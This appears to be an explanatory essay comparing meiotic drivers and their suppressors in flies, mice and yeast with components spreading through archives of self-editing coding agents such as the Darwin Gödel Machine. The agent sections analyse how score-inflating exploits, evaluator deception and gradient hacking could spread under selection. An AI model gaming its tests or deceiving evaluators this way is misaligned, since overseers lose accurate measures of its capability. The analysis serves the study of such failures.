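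Broken children have a less obvious effect. DGM counts only functioning children against a parent, so a parent whose children often break keeps a high weight and wins more draws. To see whether this pays, let q be the fraction of an agent's children that function, and let T be the number of draws it would win over some period if its weight never fell. If the rest of the archive stays about the same, and averages stand in for random draws, the number of archived children is

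√(1 + 2qT) − 1.

For T = 12, an agent whose children all function is drawn 4 times and has 4 archived children. If only a quarter function, it is drawn 6.6 times but has only 1.6 archived children. Breaking children therefore gets an agent drawn more often without producing more copies. A component is more likely to spread by helping children function. Raising the functioning share from DGM's average of 51% to 75% would give the host 27% more archived children, even if the host solved no additional tasks.

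The same formula applies to a component whose deletion would break the child. Suppose a quarter of edits would delete the component, and all children otherwise function. If deletion is harmless, the host has 4 archived children, 3 of which keep the component. If deletion is fatal, the failed children don't lower the parent's chance of being drawn again, so the system draws it more often and it has 3.4 archived children, all carriers. This resembles a sperm killer that destroys rival sperm in a male that produces more than he needs. But an agent that never had the component still has 4 archived children, so fatal deletion only reduces the component's disadvantage.

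### When a costly component can spread

Suppose a component adds nothing to its host's score and reduces the number of children that the host adds to the archive by a fraction c. Over the time in which an agent without the component adds one child, a carrier adds 1 − c. A fraction r of those children keep the component, and edits remove it from the others. Each carrier may also give rise to τ new carriers through transfer between lineages. The component's share of the archive then grows only if

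(1 − c)r + τ > 1.

This condition follows from counting carriers and is not a published result. In a clonal archive there is no transfer, so τ is zero, and r cannot exceed 1 because a host cannot pass a component to more than all of its children. The left side is then at most 1 − c. Even perfect resistance to deletion only prevents losses within lineages that already have the component. It does not spread the component to lineages that never had it, and those lineages grow faster because c does not reduce their growth.

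A driver in a sexual population spreads if 2k(1 − hs) > 1, where k is the share of a one-copy carrier's offspring that inherit it and hs is the fraction by which one copy reduces the carrier's fitness. The factor of 2 appears because a one-copy carrier ordinarily passes a gene to only half of its offspring. A driver that reaches nearly all of them can therefore spread even if it reduces the carrier's fitness by almost 50%. A clonal parent already passes its components to all of its offspring, so a component that reduces fitness must make up the loss by transfer.

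| Cost to host, c | Share of children that keep the component, r | Transfer needed, τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.145 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.335 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In the third row, the component needs a little more than one transfer for every seven children that an ordinary agent adds. The condition assumes that the component is rare, that c and r stay constant, that every transfer reaches an agent without the component, and that no agent invents it independently. It also describes averages, so it is of little use for a component with only two or three carriers.

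DGM never deletes an archived agent, so the number of agents carrying a component can rise while their share of the archive falls. With c = 0.10, r = 0.95 and no transfer, that share falls slowly, in proportion to the archive's size raised to the power −0.145. A component in 10% of a small archive would still be in about 7% after the archive had grown tenfold. DGM's main run lasted 80 rounds and discarded about half of the new agents, so chance could easily hide selection this weak.

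A component spreads much more easily if it raises its host's score. In the example with ten agents, inflating a score from 0.40 to 0.60 multiplied the host's weight by 2.7. The child penalty reduces this advantage, but for T = 12 the host still has 1.8 times as many archived children as an agent without the exploit. Even if 40% of edits removed the exploit, its share would grow. Raising the measured score is therefore the most effective way for a component to spread in a clonal archive without adding capability.

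In the hyperagent system of Zhang and colleagues, a component could raise its own r directly by changing how agents propose and apply edits, but it could not raise r above 1. To gain without a higher score or transfer, it would have to change how often its host becomes a parent, which editable selection rules might allow.

### Transfer in the Mendel Gödel Machine

At least one recent system deliberately adds transfer to this kind of archive. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses the term "clonal mutation" for the ordinary step in which an agent edits itself after examining one of its failures. The system adds "cross-lineage hybridization", which uses two agents from different lineages that have attempted the same task. If only one solved it, the failing agent receives both logs and edits its own code, using the successful attempt as a guide. The child joins the failing agent's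 lineage.

A successful agent can therefore influence agents outside its own line of descent. The failing agent has to identify a useful behaviour in the log and write its own version, since the system does not copy source files between agents. A component would spread more easily this way if it left a trace in the log and appeared to explain a success. An exploit that makes the task count as solved would also spread easily. Liu and colleagues hide private tests and test results from the agents during evolution, which makes some exploits harder to write, but a failing agent would still use a successful log as its example.

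Transfer appears to help performance. On 60 programming exercises from the Polyglot benchmark, the full system raised an agent's score from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 74.6% without hybridization. The size of the effect is uncertain because Liu and colleagues had the budget for only a few independent runs. The version without hybridization had an additional way of learning from failures, yet it scored below the simpler Huxley-Gödel Machine, which reached 77.9% with clonal edits alone.

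These scores do not give a value of τ for any one component. Measuring τ would require following a component through the archive and counting how often agents adopted it from a log. The value would probably be high for a tool that visibly solves tasks and close to zero for useless code. If so, hybridization would do little to spread a component that only burdens its host, but much more to spread one that makes its host look successful.

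### Selecting lineages instead of agents

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) keeps the clonal archive but changes how the system chooses parents. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. HGM therefore rates an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all of its descendants. The clade's success rate is the share of all tests taken by its members that they passed. HGM chooses parents by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent from a range centred near its clade's success rate and picks the agent with the highest number. The range narrows as test results accumulate. The rule does not penalise agents that already have children.

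Pooling an agent's results with those of its descendants reduces the effect of luck. Suppose an agent passes 36 of 60 tests by luck, and its five children each pass 24 of 60. In DGM the agent's recorded score remains 60%. In HGM the clade has passed 156 of 360 tests, or 43%, so the agent's advantage over its children nearly disappears. But if the agent passed 36 tests because of an exploit, and its children inherited the exploit, the clade's rate stays at 60% and now rests on six times as much evidence. Pooling therefore helps against errors that children do not inherit, but it counts an inherited exploit exactly as it would count real skill.

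HGM could also strengthen the effect by testing high-scoring agents more often, which makes their results a larger share of the clade's record. Wang and colleagues intend the record to reflect the best agents in a clade. If the best scores come from an exploit, the agents that carry it will count most in the record.

Clade scoring changes which components spread. A component that raises its host's score but makes further improvement harder does well in DGM while the host has few children, but in HGM the descendants' failures count against the host. HGM also favours parents that score modestly but have excellent children. An ancestor gets credit even for improvements it lacks. Suppose an ancestor passes 24 of 60 tests, and a later edit gives four of its descendants 36 passes each. The ancestor's clade then has a success rate of 56%, so the ancestor is likely to have more children. These children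 inherit its old code, including any other components in it, without the edit that raised the clade's score.

Timing can also distort scores in the version that runs many tests at once. Wang and colleagues observed that easy tasks tend to finish first, so an agent with few completed tests looks better than it is. This bias almost disappeared after about 50 tests. A component that made failing attempts run longer could in principle prolong the early advantage, but they report no such case.

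Wang and colleagues compared the clade rating with the best score each agent's descendants later achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation, weighted by the number of tests, was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the rating that DGM uses. This is good evidence that the clade rating predicts later scores, but not that it predicts capability, since an inherited exploit would raise both the rating and the later scores. The final scores were 56.7% for HGM and 53.3% for DGM, a difference of only two tasks.

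A separate test offers better evidence of real improvement. Wang and colleagues ran HGM on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then tested the best agent on tasks from another SWE-bench collection that were not among those 500. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent. An exploit specific to the original tasks would be unlikely to produce that gain, but one that worked on both collections could.

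### Harris's tree of self-designing programs

The calculations so far follow a component over a limited run. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what happens in the long run when programs design their own successors. Each program has fixed probabilities of proposing various successors, while people decide its fitness, which is the amount of computing power they give to its descendants. Because a successor may differ greatly from its parent, and a return to an earlier program is practically impossible, Harris places the possible programs on an infinite branching tree and lets evolution move only outward along it.

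Fitness does not have to rise on such a tree. If every program had only one possible successor, the population would follow that path even if each program were worse than the last. Long-run success depends on the lineage exponent, the factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over the long run. It equals the geometric mean over time of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. For example, a lineage whose fitness alternates between 1 and 4 grows fourfold every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2 eventually overtakes it, even though the alternating lineage has a higher ordinary average of 2.5.

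A program's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because all of the program's descendants are also the ancestor's. When every lineage has a well-defined exponent, any branch whose exponent falls below the first program's shrinks to a negligible share of the archive. This agrees with the condition for clonal archives. If a component lowers the exponent of every lineage that contains it, its hosts' share of the archive shrinks, however reliably they pass it on.

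Programs without a trait can also produce successors that have it, which Harris accounts for and the simple condition does not. In an archive, this happens when a language model writes the same component again in an unrelated lineage. Suppose selection works against a component, with c = 0.10 and r = 0.95 as before, and 2% of the children of non-carriers acquire it in this way. By the same counting of carriers, its share would settle at about 13%. Such a component can therefore remain fairly common without transfer, because the editing model keeps reinventing it.

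To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a small fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original, and its only descendants are further copies. If fitness also has a ceiling, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value that any reachable program can have or come close to. Suppose η is 5% and the ceiling is 2. Unlocked programs lose at least 5% of their descendants to locked lines, so the unlocked part of the population can grow at most 1.9-fold per generation. Locked lines with a fitness between 1.9 and 2 outgrow it, and the fittest of them outgrow the others.

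DGM does not quite satisfy this condition. Its archive preserves old agents, so a good design can become a parent again after its descendants have gone wrong. This provides part of the protection that a locked copy would. But each child is an edited version of its parent, and a parent's weight declines as it has more children, whereas fitness in Harris's model is fixed. The theorem also describes a limit over endless generations, and DGM's runs were short. The theorem therefore suggests the direction of selection in such archives, but does not predict how far a run will get.

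Harris's result on deception is the closest to the question of exploits. He splits a program into two parts, one that determines its genuine capability and one that determines how well it deceives its evaluators. Fitness is the sum of the two contributions, and successors inherit each part independently. Under η-locking, with a ceiling on fitness, both contributions approach their maximum, because when the two are independent, the highest possible sum combines the highest value of each.

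This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that deception uses up effort that would otherwise go into capability, so that a program can get either 1.0 from capability and nothing from deception, or 0.7 from capability and some amount from deception. If deception contributes 0.5, the deceptive program wins with a total of 1.2, and capability falls. If it contributes only 0.2, the total is 0.9 and honest programs win. With a trade-off, selection can turn out better or worse than in Harris's result, depending on how much the evaluators reward deception.

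Harris proposes that basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement could remove the pressure to deceive people, though he acknowledges that programs might still game the tests. DGM already selects parents by automated tests. An exploit in its archive would correspond to the second term in Harris's sum, with the test code replacing the human evaluator.

The model's main limitation here is that, as Harris states, it excludes recombination, merging codebases and partial reuse of earlier systems. It also leaves out communication between AIs and programs' responses to one another. It therefore covers clonal archives, where a component's fate depends on its lineage, but not the transfer between lineages that a component would need to spread if it lowered its program's fitness.

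### Objections to the evolutionary comparison

This analysis treats an archive as evolving, and philosophers disagree about how much natural selection can explain in AI. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. Hendrycks concluded that competition would favour selfish systems that seek power.

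Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ranks evolving populations by how closely they resemble standard cases of Darwinian evolution. In standard cases, variation is plentiful and mostly small, and traits pass from parents to offspring. AI development differs because intelligent designers direct it, often in large leaps, and share innovations between lineages. Boudry and Friederich compare it to domestication, in which people can breed animals for docility. In their view, even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines.

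DGM meets Lewontin's conditions by design. Its agents differ, their scores affect how often they become parents, and their children inherit most of their code. The domestication argument is weaker here than for products that people choose one by one. A breeder can observe whether a dog is docile, but DGM's formula uses only a score and a count of children. If an exploit raises the score without improving capability, the formula favors it, whatever the designers wanted. A defender of Boudry and Friederich could reply that people chose the formula, can read the code in the archive and can stop the run, so they can catch exploits that the formula favors if they look for them.

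Editing by a language model is also less random than mutation. The model may recognise that a component is useless and delete it, which lowers r and makes a component that reduces fitness harder to maintain than comparable DNA. But the model can also write an exploit in one step, where random mutation might need many generations. Directed editing therefore weakens the comparison with genetics but does not make the outcome safer in general. Some of the outcome then depends on what the model tends to write, rather than on selection.

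Sharing improvements freely can make agents evolve in a less Darwinian way while helping harmful components spread among them. Boudry and Friederich argue that sharing tangles lines of descent and so weakens natural selection. This is plausible for whole agents, since having a good ancestor matters less if every agent can copy that ancestor's tools. But sharing also supplies the τ in the condition above, which helps a component spread even if it harms the agents that carry it, much as sexual mixing lets harmful DNA spread in Hickey's argument.

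Hendrycks's conclusion concerns whole systems that compete with people for control. The spread of a component, such as a retry routine, is no evidence that the agents seek control. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced on their own, without human supervision. DGM's agents are far from that situation, because a fixed program outside their control decides which of them have children.

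An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a different comparison, between meiotic drive and gradient hacking. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical failure in which a network influences how this process changes it. For example, a network with an unwanted goal might behave so that any adjustment weakening the goal would also increase its errors. Training would then leave the goal in place.

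In both genetic drive and gradient hacking, part of a system interferes with the process that is supposed to improve the whole, but the mechanisms differ considerably. A driver competes with another allele for places in the next generation and needs no information about how inheritance works. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, so there are no offspring to compete for, and in most accounts of gradient hacking the network understands its own training. One could argue that such understanding is not essential, since a network might accidentally come to depend on an unwanted part in such a way that any small adjustment to that part makes the network perform worse.

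Gradient hacking in the strict sense cannot occur in DGM, because the language model's weights stay frozen. The closest equivalent is a component that the child agent would break without. In a single network under training, an unwanted part only has to avoid removal, because there are no rival networks to displace it. But in a clonal archive, even a component that can't be removed can become rarer if it puts its hosts at a disadvantage to lineages without it.

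## Drivers and suppressors observed in living genomes

In theory, harmful drivers spread only where genomes mix, and other genes in the same organism tend to evolve to suppress them. Biologists have tested parts of both predictions in flies, mice and yeast. In the best-studied cases, they know how strongly the driver biases inheritance, how it harms its carriers and what weakens it. What weakens a driver varies from case to case, and for some of the oldest drivers nobody has found anything that does.

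### Segregation Distorter in fruit flies

Segregation Distorter (SD) is a group of linked genes on the second chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In males with one SD chromosome and one ordinary second chromosome, SD kills the sperm that carry the ordinary one. The killer gene is a shortened extra copy of *RanGAP*, a gene that helps move material in and out of the cell nucleus. Its target is *Responder*, a short DNA sequence that occurs hundreds or thousands of times on most ordinary second chromosomes. SD chromosomes have too few copies of it to be sensitive, so sperm that carry SD survive.

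A strong SD chromosome paired with a sensitive one is passed to nearly all of a male's offspring, yet SD chromosomes make up less than 10% of second chromosomes in each wild population. Killing sperm reduces male fertility, and SD chromosomes also accumulate harmful mutations. Many SD chromosomes contain inversions, which prevent crossing over. This keeps the killer, the insensitive target and several drive-enhancing genes together, but also makes it harder for selection to remove harmful mutations from the same stretch of DNA.

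An ordinary chromosome could escape *Segregation Distorter* by losing the *Responder* repeats that the distorter targets, or a gene elsewhere could suppress the distorter. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, looked for both in 90 inbred strains from North Carolina. They estimated the number of *Responder* repeats in three ways and found only two strains that probably had too few to be sensitive.

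They then bred males that combined a chromosome from each strain with a strong SD chromosome, and counted how many offspring inherited the SD chromosome. Without suppressors, all of them did. Chang and colleagues counted a strain as suppressing drive if the share fell below 90%, which happened in 74 of the 88 sensitive strains. (Their abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90.) In a second set of crosses, the males had an X chromosome known to lack suppressors, and 51 strains still weakened the drive. Comparing the two sets revealed suppressors on the X chromosome in 46 strains. Some of the 51 may have resisted drive because their target was less sensitive, since drive was generally weaker against chromosomes with fewer repeats.

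This pattern fits Leigh's parliament of genes and Veller's result that unlinked genes should supply most suppressors of a strong driver. Flies could have escaped the driver by losing its target, *Responder*, but Chang and colleagues suggest that this loss may reduce fitness. If so, the loss would be advantageous only while suppressors were rare.

A gene can benefit substantially from stopping SD. Males with SD and a strong suppressor on the X chromosome had an average of 225 offspring, compared with 104 for males with SD alone. Chang and colleagues traced the suppressor to a region of 88 genes by testing 239 chromosomes that combined different parts of a suppressing X and an ordinary one.

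Few males in the wild would benefit from suppressing SD, because fewer than one in five carries a single copy if SD makes up less than 10% of second chromosomes and mating is random. Suppressors are also common in some populations without any SD, including one in Texas. These suppressors may remain from an earlier invasion by SD, or they may be ordinary genetic variants that interfere with it. The survey is therefore good evidence that suppression is widespread, but weaker evidence that SD caused it to spread.

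### Different mechanisms behind the same killer gene

The North Carolina flies had several suppressors on the X chromosome alone. Each DNA variant that marked the mapped suppressor occurred in at most half of the 39 strains with strong suppression from the X. Chang and colleagues suggest that different SD chromosomes may require different suppressors, which would explain why so many persist in the population.

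Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, found that two SD chromosomes with the same killer gene work differently. Fly cells copy *Responder* into RNA and cut the RNA into small pieces. Most of these are piRNAs, which silence repetitive DNA in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. *Responder* small RNAs were about half as abundant in testes with the SD-Mad chromosome as in a comparison without drive, but testes with SD-5, which also drives strongly, showed no such reduction.

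To check that the shortage of small RNAs accompanied drive, Edvalson and colleagues deleted the killer gene from SD-Mad. The small RNAs returned to near their normal level, and the chromosome's transmission fell to 54%. To raise the amount of *Responder* RNA, they then removed a gene called *kipferl*. This roughly doubled the RNA and reduced SD-Mad's transmission from about 97.5% to 81.5%. SD-5's transmission fell less, from nearly 100% to 94%.

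Removing *kipferl* also affects other repeated DNA, so this test could not isolate *Responder*'s effect. In a more specific test, Edvalson and colleagues inserted three copies of the *Responder* repeat into a region that produces many piRNAs. The insertion raised *Responder* RNA by about 40% and weakened SD-Mad but not SD-5. An earlier version of the insertion, which still contained a fluorescent marker gene, did not weaken SD-Mad, perhaps because the marker changed how cells processed the RNA. The evidence that *Responder* RNA affects SD-Mad is therefore good, but nobody knows how it protects sperm, and finding the killer gene would not be enough to predict which remedy works.

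### A suppressor that gains from the killing

Fission yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, has a family of genes called *wtf* that can kill spores, its equivalent of eggs and sperm. Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders studied one member, *wtf13*, in *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (2018). The gene produces two overlapping proteins, a poison that spreads to all four spores from a meiosis and an antidote that stays in the spores that inherit the gene. When only one parent had *wtf13*, 97% of the surviving spores carried it. In most sets of four, two spores lived and two died, so much of the gene's gain came from killing spores that lacked it, which reduced fertility.

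A related gene, *wtf18-2*, makes only an antidote. Bravo Núñez and colleagues first placed it at the same position as *wtf13* on the other chromosome of the pair. Every spore then inherited one gene or the other, so they all had an antidote. Fertility returned to normal, and each gene reached half of the spores.

This arrangement did not show whether *wtf18-2* protects all the spores or only those that inherit it. To find out, Bravo Núñez and colleagues used parents with both genes on one chromosome and neither on the other. Spores with both genes were eight times as common as spores with neither, so *wtf18-2* protects only the spores that inherit it. Of the surviving spores, 73.4% carried *wtf18-2* and 72.7% carried *wtf13*.

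Both genes can end up in more than half of the surviving spores. If they are unlinked and a parent has one copy of each, a quarter of its spores inherit both, a quarter only *wtf13*, a quarter only *wtf18-2* and a quarter neither. If the poison always kills unprotected spores, only those with neither gene die, and each gene is present in two-thirds of the survivors. The suppressor thus reduces the driver's transmission from 100% to 67% and raises its own from 50% to 67%. If it protected every spore, both figures would be 50%.

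*wtf18-2* had no transmission advantage on its own. It gains one only when the driver kills spores that lack an antidote, so selection favours *wtf18-2* without favouring an end to the killing. Leigh's argument does not require suppressors to restore fair inheritance, and *wtf18-2* restores it only when every spore gets an antidote.

The match between poison and antidote is quite specific. *wtf18-2* arose by chance in a laboratory strain, probably when yeast copied part of *wtf13* into an existing gene, *wtf18*. The original *wtf18* did not protect spores against *wtf13*, and changing *wtf18-2* at a single position removed its protection. A small change in the driver can also determine which suppressor works. When Bravo Núñez and colleagues deleted one short repeat from *wtf13*, they created a new driver that the original *wtf18* could suppress.

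The reference genome of fission yeast contains 12 intact *wtf* genes that appear to make only antidotes, and just 4 that might drive. Bravo Núñez and colleagues propose that many of the antidote genes are former drivers that lost their poison. If so, drivers supplied the genetic material for their own suppressors.

### R2d2 in laboratory mice

R2d2 is a stretch of mouse chromosome 2 that drives in females. Females with one R2d2 chromosome tend to keep it in the egg and discard the other in a polar body. Sometimes the egg keeps both, and the embryo dies from the extra chromosome. In the strain in which researchers traced the bias, R2d2 consists of about 36 copies of a segment 127,000 DNA letters long. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* links the drive to a high number of copies, each of which contains the gene *Cwc22*.

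A chance mutation directly tested whether the extra copies cause the bias. *A Multi-Megabase Copy Number Gain Causes Maternal Transmission Ratio Distortion* describes a family of mice that had lost most of the copies, while the surrounding DNA seemed unchanged. Females passed on the shortened version without bias. According to a commentary, *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)*, the number of copies had fallen from about 34 to 11, and litters became larger. Losing these copies therefore removed the driver's advantage and at least part of its harm to fertility.

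In one laboratory population, R2d2 rose from 50% of chromosomes to 85% in 10 generations and reached 100% by the fifteenth. If mating was random, R2d2 did no harm and males passed it on without bias, females would have had to pass it to about 67% of their offspring to produce the rise in the first 10 generations. The real bias was probably larger, because R2d2 reduces litter size.

Females with one high-copy R2d2 chromosome pass it to between 50% and 95% of their offspring, depending on their genetic background, which suggests that genes elsewhere in the genome modify the strength of the bias. Some backgrounds seem to suppress it completely, since 50% is the rate expected without any bias. No one has yet measured a gain in offspring that would explain the spread of these modifiers, as has been done for the suppressors of SD.

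In another stock, the Diversity Outbred mice, breeders intervened before R2d2 took over. The stock descends from eight strains that breeders combined to preserve genetic variety. R2d2 came from one of these strains, and its spread threatened to eliminate the other strains' DNA across a large region of chromosome 2. *Diversity Outbred Mice at 21* describes how the breeders removed the driver in five generations by using genetic markers to choose parents without it. They saved most of the variation in the region but lost some of the neighbouring DNA from R2d2's original strain.

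### B chromosomes and the loss of a safeguard

B chromosomes are extra chromosomes that an organism can do without. Some bias their own transmission. Those that appeared in one laboratory stock of *D. melanogaster* do not, but in just under 20 years they multiplied until each fly had 10 to 12 of them in addition to its four normal pairs. They reduced fitness by making chromosome 4 more likely to go to the wrong cell during meiosis.

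Hanlon and Hawley looked for an explanation in the stock in *B chromosomes reveal a female meiotic drive suppression system in Drosophila melanogaster* (2023). Its flies had one broken copy of *matrimony*, a gene that helps chromosomes separate properly in females, and a heavily rearranged third chromosome called TM3. They counted B chromosomes in mothers and daughters to measure the share that mothers passed on.

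| Mother's genetic background | B chromosomes passed on |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% |
| Broken *matrimony* and TM3, original stock | 64% |
| Broken *matrimony* and TM3, after crossing to another stock | 69% |
| Broken *matrimony* only | 57% |
| TM3 only | 53% |
| Broken *matrimony* and TM3, with a working gene added | 54% |

Strong drive required both the broken *matrimony* gene and TM3, and adding a working version of the gene ended it. Under the microscope, B chromosomes were in abnormal positions in almost 80% of egg cells from the combination with the strongest drive, compared with 15% or less in each comparison background.

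Males in the original stock passed on only 46% of their B chromosomes, which offset part of the advantage in females. Adding the rates for the two sexes gives about 1.1 copies in the next generation for each copy in this one. At that rate, one B chromosome would become eleven in about 26 generations if it did not harm the flies. The estimate is rough because the rates measured in ordinary flies were also slightly above one half.

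Hanlon and Hawley propose that *matrimony* and the system it belongs to normally suppress drive. Unlike the suppressors of SD, which block a particular driver, such a safeguard keeps inheritance fair for chromosomes in general. Even chromosome 4 reached 54.8% transmission when one copy of *matrimony* was missing. The B chromosomes did not have to evolve a way around the safeguard because it was already weakened in the laboratory stock.

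### piRNAs, transposons and copies of drivers

Transposable elements, or transposons, are hard to disable by mutation because damaging one copy does not stop the others. Animals silence transposons mainly with piRNAs, small RNAs that guide proteins to matching transposon sequences. The proteins then destroy the transposon's RNA or shut down the DNA that produces it. A large share of piRNAs comes from genome regions called piRNA clusters, which contain fragments of transposons that invaded in the past.

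The usual explanation, the trap model, is that a new transposon copies itself freely until one copy lands in a cluster by chance. The cell then makes piRNAs from that copy, and these silence matching copies elsewhere. Offspring inherit the cluster, and with it the means of recognising the transposon. A library of signatures from known exploits could serve a similar purpose for programs.

How long this takes depends on how fast the transposon copies itself and how large the clusters are. Suppose clusters occupy 3% of the genome and copies land at random. The chance that at least one of *n* copies has landed in a cluster is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which passes 50% at 23 copies and 90% at 76. With one new copy per generation in each family line, about half of the lines would have a matching cluster copy after 23 generations. Mating between lines would spread such copies faster, but some lines could still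 go much longer without one. The calculation only suggests a plausible scale for the delay.

Transposons can spread within that time. For *Rapid spread of transposable P elements in experimental populations of Drosophila melanogaster*, Good, Meister and colleagues (1989) started fly populations in which 1%, 5% or 10% of genomes contained a transposon called the P element. P elements can make the offspring of certain crosses sterile. Over 20 generations, the researchers compared the amount of P-element DNA with the flies' ability to cause or suppress this sterility. piRNAs had not yet been discovered, so the experiment cannot show when the first matching piRNAs appeared.

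Small RNAs can also suppress drivers that are not transposons. In *Drosophila simulans*, the *Dox* gene on the X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. The gene *Not much yang* (*Nmy*) restores an equal sex ratio. As Presgraves and colleagues describe, *Nmy* is a copy of *Dox* on another chromosome, and its RNA folds back on itself. The cell cuts this RNA into small pieces that match *Dox* and silence it.

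Like *wtf18-2*, *Nmy* is built from part of the driver's own sequence, but *Nmy* works through RNA and *wtf18-2* through protein. The conflict continued after *Nmy* spread. *D. simulans* and its two closest relatives, which shared a common ancestor only about 250,000 years ago, have many *Dox*-like genes between them, and each species has two suppressor genes that suppress different subsets of these genes. Edvalson and colleagues list other drivers that small RNAs suppress, including *Stellate* in flies and *Kindr* in maize.

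### Yeast experiments on mixing

Researchers can start with the same yeast strains and control how they reproduce, which makes the effect of mixing easier to separate from other differences between populations than it is in surveys of wild or laboratory genomes. Goddard, Greig and Burt (2001) did this with a homing gene called VDE in *Outcrossed sex allows a selfish gene to invade yeast populations*.

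*How driving endonuclease genes can be used to combat pests* explains how a homing gene copies itself. The gene produces an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome if that chromosome lacks the gene. The cell repairs the cut using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the gene into the gap, so a cell that began with one copy now has two.

Goddard and colleagues compared six outcrossed populations with six inbred ones. The frequency of VDE rose from 21% to 55% over four generations in the outcrossed populations. It did not change in the inbred populations, where a chromosome carrying VDE was seldom paired with one that lacked it.

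Their best-fitting model had 82% of the outcrossed populations' members come from outcrossing, with VDE reaching 74% of the spores from one-copy parents. If inbred parents have two identical chromosomes and VDE does no harm, its frequency *p* rises each generation by

0.82 × (2 × 0.74 − 1) × p(1 − p).

Starting at 21%, this gives 54% after four generations, almost exactly the observed figure.

The inbred populations also showed that any effect of VDE on the yeast's growth was below 1%. VDE therefore behaved there like the harmless component in a clonal archive that always survives edits, never transfers and keeps the same share on average. The experiment shows that outcrossing can spread an element that does not spread under inbreeding. Both sets of populations had sex, so the experiment did not compare sexual with asexual reproduction. It also did not test a harmful element.

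In 1996, Zeyl, Bell and Green compared the spread of the transposon Ty3 in sexual and asexual yeast. Biologists cite their work as evidence that sex allows transposons to colonise new genomes. More recent results suggest that sex also helps two other selfish elements spread. The 2-μm plasmid, a small circle of parasitic DNA, gained about 13 copies per cell over 22 rounds of sexual reproduction but lost about 5 in asexual populations. Defective mitochondria that could not support respiration rapidly invaded the sexual populations but not the asexual ones.

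These results support Hickey's prediction more directly than VDE does, because the plasmid burdens its host more as it multiplies and the mitochondria are clearly harmful. They are also stronger causal evidence than any survey in this field, because the researchers controlled how the yeast reproduced. But they cover only a few elements in one species of yeast, and they do not show how much mixing a harmful element needs in order to spread.

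Some selfish elements persist in species that seem to outcross too rarely to sustain them. Fission yeast has many *wtf* drivers, even though biologists had reported that it mainly inbreeds. López Hernández and colleagues found that its natural strains differ in how readily they mate with others, which may partly explain how the drivers persist. *Inteins, introns, and homing endonucleases* (Gogarten and Hilario, 2006) reviews working homing genes in species thought to be asexual or nearly so. These genes may persist because the species exchange more DNA than biologists had believed.

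### Which drivers biologists find

Known drivers are a biased sample, partly because the evidence that a driver succeeded can disappear. Once the homing gene is on every chromosome in a population, it has nothing left to cut. Selection then stops preserving its enzyme, and mutations eventually destroy the gene's activity.

Goddard and Burt (1999) surveyed 20 yeast species for another homing gene, omega, and found it working in some, broken in others and missing from the rest. Closely related species did not tend to share a state, and omega's family tree did not match that of its hosts. Both findings suggest that omega had moved between species. A homing gene can survive by moving to new species before it decays in old ones, so biologists may find it active in one species long after it has stopped driving in another.

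A suppressed driver is also hard to detect, but crosses can expose it by combining it with a genome that lacks the suppressor. Crosses can also expose a driver that once became universal, provided some chromosomes now lack it. Presgraves and colleagues give an example from the fungus *Podospora anserina*. The spore-killing gene *Spok2* was probably once present in every strain, but a later deletion removed it from about 13% of them. Crossing a strain that has the gene with one that has lost it makes the killing visible again.

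How easily people notice a driver depends on the trait it affects as well as the strength of its bias. Edvalson and Larracuente (2025), in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, note that geneticists found the classic drivers by chance, usually because their effects were large. A skewed sex ratio is easy to notice, whereas a bias on an unmarked chromosome changes nothing a breeder would see. Counting offspring can also reveal a bias, though weaker biases require more offspring. Ten offspring will usually reveal a driver that reaches 95% of them, but one that reaches 52% requires about 4,900 for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual significance threshold.

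These gaps make it impossible to estimate from known cases what share of drivers organisms suppress. Drivers that vanished after suppression are missing from the sample, so a simple count could understate how well suppression works. Drivers that won and then decayed are also missing, so the count could instead overstate it. The known cases do show that both drive and suppression occur, and some show how. Presgraves and colleagues argue that researchers should now search genomes for traces of drive instead of waiting for unusual offspring ratios.

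### Drivers that persist without known suppressors

In some cases where biologists have watched a driver spread, suppressors have followed within years. The *Paris* driver of *D. simulans* is on the X chromosome and causes males to have mostly daughters. Over about two decades, it spread from southeast Africa to islands in the Indian Ocean and north to Egypt. Price and colleagues report that suppressors followed a few years behind. Once suppressors reached a population, they spread quickly and restored a normal sex ratio.

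The mouse t-haplotype, by contrast, is hundreds of thousands to millions of years old, and nobody has found a suppressor of its drive. At least four driving genes in the t-haplotype disrupt how sperm swim, but sperm that carry it have a protective version of the affected protein. Five inversions keep the driving genes and the protective version inherited together. The inversions have also allowed harmful mutations to accumulate, which is why two copies of the t-haplotype are often lethal or cause sterility. Because of this harm, selection should strongly favor other genes that suppress the drive.

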